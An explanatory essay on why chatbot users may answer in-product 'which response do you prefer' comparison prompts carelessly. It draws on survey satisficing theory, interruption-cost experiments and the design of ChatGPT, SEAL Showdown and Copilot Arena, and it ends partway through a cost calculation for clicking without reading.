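# Satisficing and low-effort responses to in-product comparison prompts

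## What an in-product comparison prompt asks of a user

A comparison prompt is a request, made in the middle of a conversation, for a chatbot user to choose between two answers to the same message. For example, someone asks ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet formula and gets two answers with the question "Which response do you prefer?" The person clicks one and goes back to the spreadsheet. The company can use such judgments about which answer was better to rank its models or train new ones.

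For a user who wants a spreadsheet formula, reading two answers closely enough to tell which is better takes effort that may do little for the spreadsheet, and clicking either answer dismisses the prompt. Survey researchers call it satisficing when people give an answer that seems good enough instead of making the effort the best answer would need. It's natural to suspect that users do the same with comparison prompts, but companies publish very little about how people respond to them. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring settings such as experimental tools, public comparison sites, paid annotation and ordinary surveys.

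ChatGPT users often call the comparison prompt "A/B testing", which is slightly misleading. In an ordinary A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and watches what they do, and the users don't have to know about it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two on the grounds that choosing between answers takes users more work than having their usage data collected.

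### From the trigger to the next message

OpenAI does not seem to have published a description of how its prompt works. The fullest account of a similar system is Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a chat application where registered users can talk to models from many providers. It uses the choices they make there to build a public leaderboard, SEAL Showdown.

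The product controls when the comparison prompt appears. Scale AI's application shows it "periodically", but the company has not published how often. The user can decline before seeing either answer. If the user agrees, the model they were already talking to (the "in-flow" model) and a competitor both answer the same message. Scale AI picks the competitor, favoring pairs of models that have few comparisons or uncertain results. Both answers stream onto the screen at the same time, without the models' names.

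In ChatGPT, the two answers seem to come from different versions of OpenAI's models. A user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the prompt as opening with "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an example from an earlier version of ChatGPT and describes it as two completions from different beta models. The two answers are very close in content, which Lambert takes as a sign of how noisy this kind of data can be.

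The user then makes a choice, and the product stores a record. Google gives the most explicit list of what such a record contains. Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, has a feature called Inline Preference Voting. According to Google's *Feedback* policy as of late October 2026, a vote there sends Google the conversation history, any uploaded files, both answers, the user's preference, and details of the model and its settings.

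The conversation has to continue from one of the two answers. In SEAL Showdown, it continues from the winner, or from the in-flow answer if the user declares a tie. The application then reveals which models wrote the answers and nudges the user to switch to the winning model. Lambert describes continuing from the chosen answer as the traditional arrangement wherever people give preferences at every turn. This gives the user some reason to choose well, since a bad pick means continuing from a bad answer. That reason mostly disappears when either answer would do for the task, and those are the pairs that take careful reading to tell apart.

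### What the user is able to answer

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension of the same name for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer pauses, the extension offers two continuations of the code, one above the other, in random order. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one. The researchers count the acceptance as a vote, without ever asking the programmer which one they prefer.

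| Interface | Date of description | Possible answers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's prompt | User reports, mostly undated; one from May 2025 or earlier | One answer or the other | Users report none |
| Google AI Studio, Inline Preference Voting | October 2026 | The preferred answer | Feedback is "always voluntary"; Google describes no skip button |
| SEAL Showdown | September 2025 | Left, right, both good, both bad | Skip, before the answers appear |
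| Copilot Arena | February 2025 | Tab or Shift-Tab | Keep typing |

These differences affect what a recorded choice can mean. A user who thinks both answers are wrong can tell Scale AI so. In ChatGPT, going by the forum post *Stupid Feature*, the same user has to pick the less bad one, and OpenAI receives a decisive vote (a choice of one answer rather than a tie or a rejection of both). The user can also abandon the chat, as the poster who quotes the newer wording does.

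Scale AI lets users skip a comparison before the answers appear, to reduce bias. Presumably, if people could skip after seeing the answers, they would skip some kinds of pairs, such as long ones, more than others, and the remaining votes would no longer represent all pairs. A skip option may or may not also make the remaining choices more careful.

In Copilot Arena, users can easily keep typing without voting, and they nearly always do. Over three months the tool served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, roughly one vote for every 390 suggestions. Researchers can learn little about preference from the suggestions that received no vote, because the programmer may have found both completions bad, already known what to write, or not looked.

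Layout also limits what a user can do before choosing. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, one ChatGPT user reports that the whole answer box acts as the voting button, so selecting code to test it counts as a vote. If that is right, the interface prevents users from testing two pieces of code before choosing, which is the most sensible way to compare them. *[Topic] A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a thread online by May 2025, describes side-by-side boxes too narrow for complex answers. Both are single users' accounts, and OpenAI may have changed the design since.

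Not every chatbot company documents a comparison prompt. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* (April 2026) covers only "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons for the Gemini app, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (August 2026) covers only thumbs up and thumbs down for Claude. Users choose when to press these buttons, and they rate one answer at a time. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, interrupts users with the question "How is Claude doing this session?", but Anthropic's *Data usage* page (May 2026) identifies this as a satisfaction rating. Users can dismiss it or turn it off.

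### Three settings

ChatGPT, Google AI Studio, SEAL Showdown and Copilot Arena all ask users to compare responses while they are doing something else, although Copilot Arena interrupts them much less than the others do.

Visitors to public comparison sites come to compare models, or at least know that the site is for comparing them. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best known. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes another, run by the French government. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation, react to single messages or vote for one model overall. The visitor learns which models they were only after giving feedback. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes without paying anyone.

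Paid annotators compare answers as a job, typically following instructions like Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* of June 2023. They have to read the prompt and both responses, then place a slider between 1 (A is much better) and 8 (B is much better). The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees a tie must still favor one response slightly by choosing 4 or 5. Companies pay hundreds of thousands of dollars or more for such data, and they check it. According to Lambert, companies should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems.

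Results from one setting may not hold in another. Annotators have instructions, time and supervision, but they often judge answers to questions they didn't write and have no use for the answers afterwards. A user interrupted by an in-product prompt knows what the question meant and has to rely on the answer, but has no instructions and wants to get back to their task. Visitors to a comparison site chose to go there, so they probably mind comparing answers less, but they may have made up a question just to see what happens.

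The categories also overlap more than their labels suggest. Termignon and colleagues call participation in compar:IA entirely voluntary, but they expect more than 1.5 million students to reach the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme, and schools and universities already use it widely. A pupil doing an exercise may behave more like a survey respondent than a curious visitor. SEAL Showdown prompts people in mid-conversation, as ChatGPT does, but its users have a median age of 31 and 88.6% of them have a college degree. Most have little practice at comparing responses, though, since about 60% had taken part in three comparisons or fewer.

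There is some direct evidence that the setting changes results. Chi and colleagues compared their Copilot Arena ranking of ten coding models with Chatbot Arena's rankings and found a rank correlation of 0.62 with its coding leaderboard and 0.48 with its general one (1 would mean the same order). They attribute the mismatch to differences in data and tasks. Only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts ask for code to fill a gap in existing code, which is most of what Copilot Arena's users need. Because the tasks differ so much, the correlations don't measure attention. They are also rough, since they cover only ten models.

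### From a choice to a ranking or a training label

SEAL Showdown, Copilot Arena and compar:IA all turn choices into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and derives win probabilities from differences in strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give 50%. If users choose A over B in 60% of comparisons, the gap a − b that fits this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If B also beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 0.81, and the formula predicts that A would beat C in 69% of comparisons, even if no user has compared the two. This makes the formula useful when there are many competitors and few votes for each pair.

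In real data, the pairwise comparisons are never perfectly consistent, so the analyst looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so the analyst has to fix one model's score by hand. Scale AI sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and rescales the scores to resemble Elo ratings in chess. It counts a tie as half a win for each model. Its formula allows only three outcomes, so it apparently treats "both good" and "both bad" as the same outcome.

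The gaps on such a leaderboard are smaller than they look. On 20 September 2025, SEAL Showdown ranked GPT-5 Chat first with 1,112.6 points, Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1,093.6 and o4-mini last with 993.1. If Scale AI follows the usual Elo convention, GPT-5 Chat would beat Claude Opus 4.1 in about 53% of comparisons and o4-mini in about 67%, with length, formatting and loading time held equal.

Developers train a reward model on preference choices to score answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot. The usual method uses the same formula, but a and b are now the scores of two answers instead of the strengths of two competitors. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. The label is usually just "chosen" or "rejected". Lambert notes that developers reduce ratings to this binary form even when annotators use an eight-point scale, as in Anthropic's early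 work. A click therefore produces the same label whether the user read both answers or neither, unless the developer keeps and uses other information, such as the time taken.

### What companies disclose

According to Lambert, whether users' choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the application, and companies are vague about it. Google's AI Studio policy allows Google to use votes to develop its products and "machine learning technologies", which covers both training and evaluation. The stated purpose of the voting is to understand which outputs users find helpful, and the policy is no more specific than that.

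OpenAI does not spell out whether it may train on a conversation because the user answered a comparison prompt. The June 2026 version of its *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that when users give feedback, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. The example given is thumbs up or thumbs down. The same rule plausibly covers comparison choices, since the comparison prompt tells users that they are "giving feedback". Neither OpenAI's policy page of the same title, dated 13 March 2026, nor the entries from 21 September to 30 October 2026 in its *ChatGPT release notes* mention comparison choices. Anthropic, by contrast, rules out training on responses to its Claude Code survey.

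None of these documents gives the figures that would show how carefully people choose, such as how often a prompt appears, how many users ignore it or how long the others take to answer. Scale AI explains its method in detail but has promised not to share the underlying preference data with outsiders. The French government publishes compar:IA's votes under an open licence, but those votes come from people who went to a website to compare chatbots.

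## Satisficing: why people give answers that are good enough

Without such figures, the best available account of how carefully people choose comes from survey research. Survey researchers have tried for decades to get careful answers from people who gain little by giving them.

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who used it in the 1950s to describe how people decide when finding the best option would take too much effort. Someone looking for a flat, for example, has a rough idea of what they need and takes the first place that meets it, rather than viewing every flat in the city. This is often sensible, since viewing more flats takes time and may not turn up a better one. Barge and Gehlbach (2012), in *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data*, trace the idea to Simon's work on consumers, some of whom put just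 enough energy into a demanding choice to reach a satisfactory decision.

The psychologist Jon Krosnick and the sociologist Duane Alwin applied the idea of satisficing to surveys. Interviewers ask people to recall how often they saw a doctor last year, or to rate their satisfaction with their whole life, and offer little in return. In *Satisficing* (1987), Krosnick and Alwin suspected that many people start out willing but soon lose interest. Krosnick set out the full theory in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the starting point for most later research on the subject.

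### Four steps and six shortcuts

Krosnick built on psychologists' shared model of how people answer questions. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988), for example, divides answering an attitude question into four steps. A person works out what the question means (comprehension), searches memory for relevant beliefs and feelings (retrieval), combines them into a view (judgment) and fits that view to the answers on offer (reporting).

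In a comparison prompt, comprehension includes reading both answers. Retrieval means recalling what the answer is for and anything the user already knows about the topic. The user then compares the two answers and clicks. Reading is a much larger share of the work than in a typical survey question, where the options are usually a few words long and the hard part is remembering.

Krosnick calls it optimizing when someone carries out all four steps thoroughly. In weak satisficing, people go through every step carelessly and tend to stop at the first acceptable option. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgment. They look for a cue in the question that points to a defensible answer, and pick arbitrarily if they find none. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a continuum from full effort to almost none, so the line between weak and strong satisficing is not sharp.

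His 1991 paper lists six shortcuts. The last column below is not his, and gives the nearest thing a chatbot user could do.

| Shortcut in a survey | Form | Nearest equivalent in a comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first acceptable option | Weak | Reading one answer, finding it fine and clicking it |
| Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Weak | None, since the prompt asserts nothing about the answers |
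| Preferring to keep things as they are | Strong | None while the product hides which model wrote which answer |
| Giving every item in a list the same rating | Strong | Clicking the same side every time |
| Saying "don't know" | Strong | Skipping or declaring a tie, where the product allows it |
| Choosing at random | Strong | Clicking either answer without reading |

### The three conditions

According to Krosnick, people satisfice more when the task is difficult, when they are less able to do it and when they are less motivated. Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *Satisficing in Surveys*, write his model as

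p(satisficing) = a₁(task difficulty) / (a₂(ability) × a₃(motivation))

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. It's hard to calculate anything real with this. Ability and motivation have no natural units, and the ratio can exceed 1, which a probability can't. But the form of the equation does make a claim, which is that the conditions multiply. Making a question harder should matter more for someone who is tired or knows little about the topic than for a keen expert.

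For Krosnick, difficulty includes the effort of understanding the question and options and handling the information, as well as distractions. A comparison prompt with two long answers involves all of these. The user has to keep the first answer in mind while reading the second and notice where they differ, which is hardest when the answers are nearly the same, as in Lambert's example from ChatGPT. The user's own unfinished task is also a distraction.

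Krosnick uses "ability" to mean general skill at complex thinking, practice at thinking about the topic, and already having a view on it. Comparison prompts probably do worst on this factor. Pollsters usually ask people for their own opinions, whereas chatbot users often ask about something because they don't know it. Someone who can't tell whether a tax rule applies to them is badly placed to judge which of two explanations of the rule is right.

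Motivation depends on how much a person enjoys thinking, how important the topic is to them, whether they believe the survey will do any good, how the interviewer behaves and how tired they are. A chatbot user gets no reward for a careful comparison and has no interviewer to impress. ChatGPT's prompt mentions "a new version of ChatGPT", which suggests a purpose, but the only effect of the choice that the user sees is which answer the conversation continues from.

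Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe and gets two of about 80 words each. One needs buttermilk, which she doesn't have. She has made pancakes before, so she sees the problem almost at once and picks the other recipe. Satisficing would save her hardly any effort.

The next day she asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit and gets two 600-word explanations. They agree for four paragraphs and then disagree about an exception. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes five minutes, compared with 40 seconds for the recipes. Even after reading both, she may not know which is right, because she doesn't know the law. She might read the first one, find it plausible and click it, which would be weak satisficing. Or she might pick whichever looks more thorough, which would be strong satisficing.

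She also cares far more about the deposit than about the pancakes, which should make her more careful. Suppose the legal comparison is five times as difficult for her and she is half as able to judge it. In Krosnick's model, her motivation would then have to be ten times as high for her to be no more likely to satisfice than she was with the recipes. Higher stakes can make up for the difficulty, but they may have to be very high. These numbers are invented, and the real increase in motivation needed could be much smaller.

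### Inattentive responding, and how common it is

Inattentive responding, also called careless responding, means answering without attending to the content of the question. It overlaps with satisficing, but each can occur without the other. If the woman studies the first legal explanation, finds it convincing and never looks at the second, she is satisficing, though she paid attention to the first. If she clicks the left-hand answer without reading anything, she is both satisficing and inattentive. If she means to compare the two properly but the phone rings and she clicks while talking, she is inattentive without having chosen to save effort.

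Researchers often treat the two as one problem. Oppenheimer and colleagues (2009), for instance, use Krosnick's theory to explain why participants in experiments skim instructions or answer haphazardly. That's reasonable for people who don't read at all, but a test of whether someone read the instructions would probably miss the woman who carefully read only one of the two explanations.

Estimates of how common these behaviors are depend heavily on what researchers count. Psychologists compared several detection methods on undergraduates taking a long survey for course credit, and classed about 10–12% of them as careless. The methods included trick questions, checks on the consistency of answers, response times and asking students how diligent they had been. Some careless students answered randomly and others followed a pattern, and no single method caught both. In a later review, *Dealing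 with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, Ward and Meade (2023) recommend different levels of screening.

Two other surveys show how much the estimate can vary within the same data. Krosnick and Alwin used the 1980 General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked about 470 American adults to rate how important it is for a child to have each of 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners. They expected satisficers to give every quality the same high rating. Barge and Gehlbach studied an online survey of 20,952 students in Lithuania and looked for students who quit early, gave identical answers throughout a block of questions, skipped questions or rushed.

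| Survey | What counts as satisficing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 1980 | Same rating for all 13 qualities | Almost 10% |
| American adults, 1980 | Same rating for at least 11 of 13 | About 21% |
| American adults, 1980 | Same rating for at least 9 of 13 | About 42% |
| Lithuanian students | At least one of the four behaviors | 61% |
| Lithuanian students | At least two | 13% |
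| Lithuanian students | All four | Under 1% |

I wouldn't read much into the 61%. It includes any student who skipped even one of about 75 questions, and 39% of the students did. The rushing score is also positive for anyone who worked faster than the most common pace, which must include some people who read quickly. *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response* (2014), a set of conference slides, cites a study in which between 14% and 46% of respondents were unmotivated and inattentive, so even a single study can produce a wide range.

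A high rate of satisficing doesn't always mean badly damaged data. In *Assessing survey satisficing*, Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019) examined a survey of 409,721 school students and found that satisficing was widespread but harmed data quality less than they had expected.

None of these percentages can be used to estimate the share of chatbot users who choose carelessly. Most come from long questionnaires, where people have time to get bored, while a comparison prompt is a single question. But the people in these surveys had at least agreed to take a survey, unlike chatbot users who are shown a comparison prompt.

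### How well the theory has done

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015 that compared the quality of answers between groups of respondents or versions of a survey. Of the articles that looked at task difficulty, 74% found that it had a statistically significant effect. The figures were 68% for motivation and 61% for ability. These results seem to support Krosnick's theory, although journals tend to prefer positive results, and some of the significant effects were the opposite of what the theory predicts.

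The results also vary a lot by shortcut. Of 33 articles on whether people favor an option because of its place in the list, 22 reported effects that fit the theory and 6 reported effects that contradicted it. For giving every item the same rating, 15 articles fit the theory and 12 contradicted it, which is very weak support. Only 2 of the 141 articles looked at random choice, so these articles offer little evidence about the easiest shortcut in a comparison prompt.

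There is less evidence that the three conditions multiply. Roberts and colleagues found 64 articles that could have tested how the conditions combine, and only half reported a significant interaction. The calculation about the landlord therefore relies on one of the less well-supported parts of the theory.

Difficulty has the best support of the three. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup's telephone surveys and found that the order of the options mattered more when questions were harder to understand, especially for the least educated respondents. *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* (Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu, 2017) found that people gave round numbers more often when the question was harder, or when they were less able or less motivated. People rounded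 less when they used their financial records. This fits the theory, but someone reading a figure off a bank statement has no need to round it, even if they are making little effort.

Researchers mostly use education as a stand-in for ability. In the child-qualities survey, more educated people varied their ratings more, but the correlation was modest (0.25). Education is also a weak indicator of whether a particular person can judge a particular legal explanation.

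The evidence on motivation fits the theory less well. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to take more care than non-parents over questions about children, since the topic matters more to them, but found no significant difference. In his 1999 review, Krosnick reports a similarly unexpected result from another study, in which the order of the options influenced people who thought the topic important as much as people who didn't. Being a parent is a crude measure of caring about a question, but two failures to find the expected effect are worth taking seriously.

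Most of these studies surveyed people once. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, ran an experiment with about 2,600 members of a German online panel to see whether people satisfice more or less with practice. They randomly assigned some members to answer the same questions in six successive surveys and others to answer them only in the last. They found satisficing in all six surveys, with no change over time. Ability and motivation didn't affect this trend, though they may still affect how much people satisfice.

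I think the experiment gives only weak evidence that users won't become more careless as they see more comparison prompts. The panel members were paid for each survey and had a month or more between surveys, and over a third had dropped out by the end. If the most bored people left, the rest could look steadier than the original group would have been.

### The circularity objection

Much of this research has a more basic problem. Researchers can't observe satisficing directly, so they usually infer it from the answers and then use it to explain those same answers.

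In the child-qualities survey, someone who rates all 13 qualities "extremely important" might be saving effort, or might really think it extremely important that children be honest, polite, responsible and so on. If less educated people were more likely to hold that view sincerely, Krosnick and Alwin would have found the same correlation with education even if nobody had satisficed. They admit that they have no clear-cut way to tell whether a respondent is satisficing.

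Krosnick and Alwin also found evidence in the correlations between ratings. Earlier researchers had asked people to rank the qualities they valued in children, and found that those who valued self-direction tended to value conformity less. In the ratings, the correlation between the two was only −0.12. When Krosnick and Alwin removed people who gave nearly everything the same rating, it strengthened to −0.47, much closer to the pattern in the rankings. They would expect this if satisficers had been hiding the true relationship. But people who rate everything alike push correlations upward even when their answers are sincere, so some of the change may not be due to removing satisficers.

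The theory is also hard to refute in practice. Roberts and colleagues note that when researchers don't find the predicted effects, they tend to conclude that nobody in that survey was satisficing, and hardly ever that the theory is wrong. Very few researchers have measured satisficing directly, for example by asking respondents about it. Asking might not settle the matter, because mental shortcuts can be automatic, although Krosnick often writes as if people decide to save effort. A person who takes a shortcut automatically may believe that they compared the options.

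Unreliable answers also have other explanations. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people don't have a single settled opinion on most political issues, and answer with whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. On this account, someone can give different answers on different days while trying equally hard each time. A chatbot user comparing two answers that are good in different ways could likewise prefer the concise one on Monday and the detailed one on Tuesday.

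The pooled Gallup experiments avoid the worst of the circularity. Gallup randomly varied the order of the options, so sincere opinions can't explain why the two orders produced different results. Holbrook and colleagues also measured how hard each question was from its wording, such as sentence length, rather than from people's answers. This is much better evidence, but it doesn't prove that people were saving effort, because someone who tries hard can still forget the first half of a complicated question that an interviewer reads over the phone.

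To identify satisficing in comparison data, an analyst needs evidence of effort besides the choices themselves. If users keep choosing the longer answer, they may be going by length because it's easy to see, or they may like longer answers. If they choose each of two models half the time, they may be clicking at random, or the models may be equally good.

### What is different about a chatbot user

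The biggest difference from a survey is that the chatbot user wrote the question and needs the answer, which makes comprehension easier and gives them something at stake. The woman with the landlord could lose her deposit, whereas nothing happens to a survey respondent who gives a careless opinion about unemployment.

This should raise her motivation, and I expect her to be more careful than a bored student on question 60. I'm less sure that it makes her *compare* more carefully. Survey evidence is mixed on whether people take more care over topics that matter to them, as the parents showed. She also needs only one explanation she can rely on, so she might read the first one twice, check it against a government website and never open the second.

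Her approach is a sensible way to solve her own problem, and Simon's flat-hunter would do much the same. But the company records her click as a judgment she never made, that the first explanation is better than the second. If she cared even more about the deposit, she might well put the extra effort into checking the explanation she had already read.

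## Interruption costs and picking at random to dismiss the prompt

A comparison prompt burdens users with the effort of comparing two answers and with an interruption cost, which is the time, errors and annoyance of leaving a task and having to resume it. Suppose the woman with the deposit is halfway through a letter to her landlord when she asks the chatbot her question. Whatever she does about the two explanations, she then has to work out where she was in the letter.

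### What happens to the task she left

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) gives a widely used account of this. It treats a goal, such as finishing the paragraph about the deposit, as an ordinary memory. Each goal has an activation level, roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does. Many earlier models kept goals in a stack, so that a person who dealt with the top one found the next exactly as they had left it. Altmann and Trafton think psychologists adopted the stack for convenience and had little evidence for it. On their account, goals fade gradually, as other memories do, and old ones linger as clutter.

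When an interruption arrives, the person forms a new goal and has to strengthen it until it is more active than the older goals in memory, which takes a moment. Meanwhile, the suspended goal fades. To recover it, the person needs a cue that they linked to the goal when they stopped and that is still there when they return, such as a half-written sentence with the cursor at the end. Activation also fluctuates at random, so a weakened goal is sometimes less active than an older one, and the person resumes the wrong task.

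Altmann and Trafton tested the theory by simulating how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs and must repeatedly postpone one move to make another possible. Other researchers tested it by interrupting people. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) did this during a similar puzzle and found that people needed extra time to recover the suspended goal, especially after a long or complex interruption. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) ran three experiments with a different task and also found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions.

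If this carries over to chatbots, careful users lose time both in reading the responses and in returning to their work. Reading two long explanations of tenancy law is a longer and more demanding interruption than clicking one of them immediately, so the woman who reads both should also take longer to get back into her letter. If she clicks at once, the paragraph she was writing is still fresh in her mind.

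The theory also gives some reason to think that comparison prompts are milder than other interruptions. Both answers are about what the user was working on, so they may themselves serve as cues. She also had to read one answer anyway, so only the second answer and the choice interrupt her.

### How much an interruption costs

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people a series of computer tasks designed to take about 30 seconds each. They added a side question to two out of every three tasks. People had to pick the best title for a news summary, or decide whether to buy or sell shares after a piece of company news. For half the participants, the side question covered the screen midway through a task. The other half got the same questions between tasks, so both groups had the same amount of work.

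The times below compare tasks that Bailey and Konstan interrupted with tasks they did not, all within the interrupted group. The annoyance ratings compare the two groups on a scale from 1 (not annoying) to 25 (intolerable).

| Main task | Seconds without interruption | Seconds with interruption | Annoyance, side question between tasks | Annoyance, side question during a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
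| Adding four numbers mentally | 31.5 | 39.1 | 10.3 | 17.2 |
| Reading a passage | 45.9 | 49.3 | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| Counting words in a grid | 15.3 | 19.3 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Reading a tournament chart | 34.7 | 38.3 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Ticking matching words | 16.2 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 | 32.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Bailey and Konstan conclude that interruptions tend to slow people more on harder tasks. Counting doesn't quite fit, because it had the largest percentage slowdown (27%) although people ranked it only third for difficulty. Adding and counting both require people to keep a running total in their heads, which they lose when something covers the screen, whereas a half-completed form shows where they stopped. Altmann and Trafton's theory would predict this difference. The woman's half-written letter is more like the form.

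The interrupted group also made about twice as many errors, roughly two in every ten tasks instead of one, but they made no more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption held some attention in reserve for it. Chatbot users probably see comparison prompts far less often than the study's two tasks in three, so they have less reason to do this.

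In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke found that interruptions made people work faster. They asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human resources manager answering a backlog of emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question. The emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes with interruptions, not counting the time spent on the supervisor's questions. When interrupted, people made no more mistakes and were no less polite.

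People worked faster when interrupted, but they also felt more stressed and frustrated. On a 20-point scale, they rated their stress at 6.9 without interruptions and above 9 with them, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and colleagues think people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. Some of the increase in speed came from writing less, since the emails were about 7% shorter when the supervisor asked about human resources.

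The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Bailey and Konstan compared interrupted and uninterrupted tasks within one group. When they compared whole groups, they found no significant difference in time spent on main tasks. Someone can lose four seconds each time they resume and still finish sooner by hurrying through everything else. In both experiments, people disliked the interruptions, and this effect was larger and more consistent than the loss of time.

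Mark and colleagues also tested whether an interruption is less disruptive when it is on the same subject as the task. In one round the supervisor asked about human resources, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for the company party. The difference in speed was not significant. Making a comparison prompt relevant to the user's work may therefore reduce disruption less than one would hope, although the supervisor's questions, unlike the second answer in a comparison, gave people nothing they could use in their emails.

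Field data gives much larger numbers. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged what 27 office workers did on their own computers for two weeks. The workers switched to the program that alerted them within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant message alerts. They then stayed away from their work for 8 to 9.5 minutes on average, and took a further 11 to 16.5 minutes to settle back into what they had been doing. After 27% of alerts, they took more than two further hours to resume work in the window they had been using.

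These figures don't apply to comparison prompts. An email alert leads to an inbox full of other things to do, and people in the study used the break to read and send more messages, whereas a comparison prompt doesn't lead to other tasks. Iqbal and Horvitz also had no comparison group without alerts, and everyone they interviewed said they habitually checked their email unprompted, so the alerts can't account for all of the delay. The three or four seconds that people lost in Bailey and Konstan's experiment are probably a better guide to how long it takes to get back to work after a brief question.

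### How people treat the question that interrupts them

All these measurements concern the main task. The interruption researchers mostly ignored the quality of answers to the interrupting question, which matters to a company that collects comparisons.

People in Bailey and Konstan's study answered side questions about 15% faster when the question interrupted a task than when it came between tasks (23.9 seconds against 28.0 for the news summaries, and 15.5 against 18.6 for the shares). Bailey and Konstan think people hurried to get back to the task. People also rated the same questions as more annoying to answer when they interrupted a task, at 12.9 out of 25 compared with 7.6 between tasks.

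The difference in speed is the closest the interruption experiments come to measuring how carefully people would answer a comparison prompt, but it is a rough measure and fell just short of statistical significance. Bailey and Konstan didn't score the responses, because they thought the side questions had no objectively right answers, so the faster group may have been careless or just efficient. They also warn that people might not hurry outside the laboratory, where nobody tells them to work as fast as they can. Chatbot users get no such instructions, but many will have their own deadlines.

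People in the experiment also had to answer the side question before they could go on. Computer security researchers have studied messages that people can dismiss. *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, the BYU Marriott business school's summary of *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), reports that 87% of people disregarded a security message that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid the most attention to messages that appeared after a video, after they had interacted with a website, or while a page was loading.

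Exploratory research by Williams suggests that busy people also scrutinise messages less when they do respond. People were more likely to accept fraudulent software updates when the message interrupted a demanding memory task than when it came after the task, although this depended on what the message said. The careless response in Jenkins and colleagues' study was to ignore the message rather than accept it, but in both studies people gave less thought to a message when their minds were on something else.

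A comparison prompt may do better than these messages, because it arrives when the user has just sent something and is waiting for a reply. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted 16 students with a full-screen pop-up question while they edited a document, summarised a video or searched the web. Other people had already marked the natural breaks in recordings of these tasks. Students found the pop-up 56% less annoying at a natural break, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, than at the worst moments, such as halfway through a correction.

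Users who have just sent a chatbot a message are waiting for the answer, so the prompt gives them a job just when they expected help, even though sending a message looks like a natural break of this kind. They may also have left the task in the other window at a bad point, as the woman did when she stopped halfway through a paragraph because she couldn't finish it without knowing the law.

### The cheapest way out

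A user who sees a comparison prompt can read both answers and judge them, skip the prompt, abandon the chat, or click either answer without reading.

Suppose a man doing his household budget asks a chatbot how a spreadsheet function works and gets two 300-word explanations. He has to read one of them anyway, so only the extra time matters. Reading the other takes 75 seconds at 240 words a minute. If he needs 15 seconds to decide between them and 5 to get back to the spreadsheet, slightly more than people lost in Bailey and Konstan's experiment, then reading and judging both adds 95 seconds in total.

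Picking a response at random takes the user one second. Using a visible skip button takes two seconds, because the user has to notice it, and using one inside a menu takes 15. Starting a new chat and explaining the problem again takes 60 seconds.

If he doesn't compare the explanations, he might end up with the worse one. Say that one explanation is clearly worse in a fifth of comparisons, and that getting stuck with it costs him a minute of asking again. He'd get the worse one half the time, so the average cost is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 seconds. This applies to everything except reading both. Finally, suppose he feels slightly bad about making up an answer, and would spend three seconds to avoid it. The full cost of clicking without reading is

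k + h + pL/2 = 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 seconds

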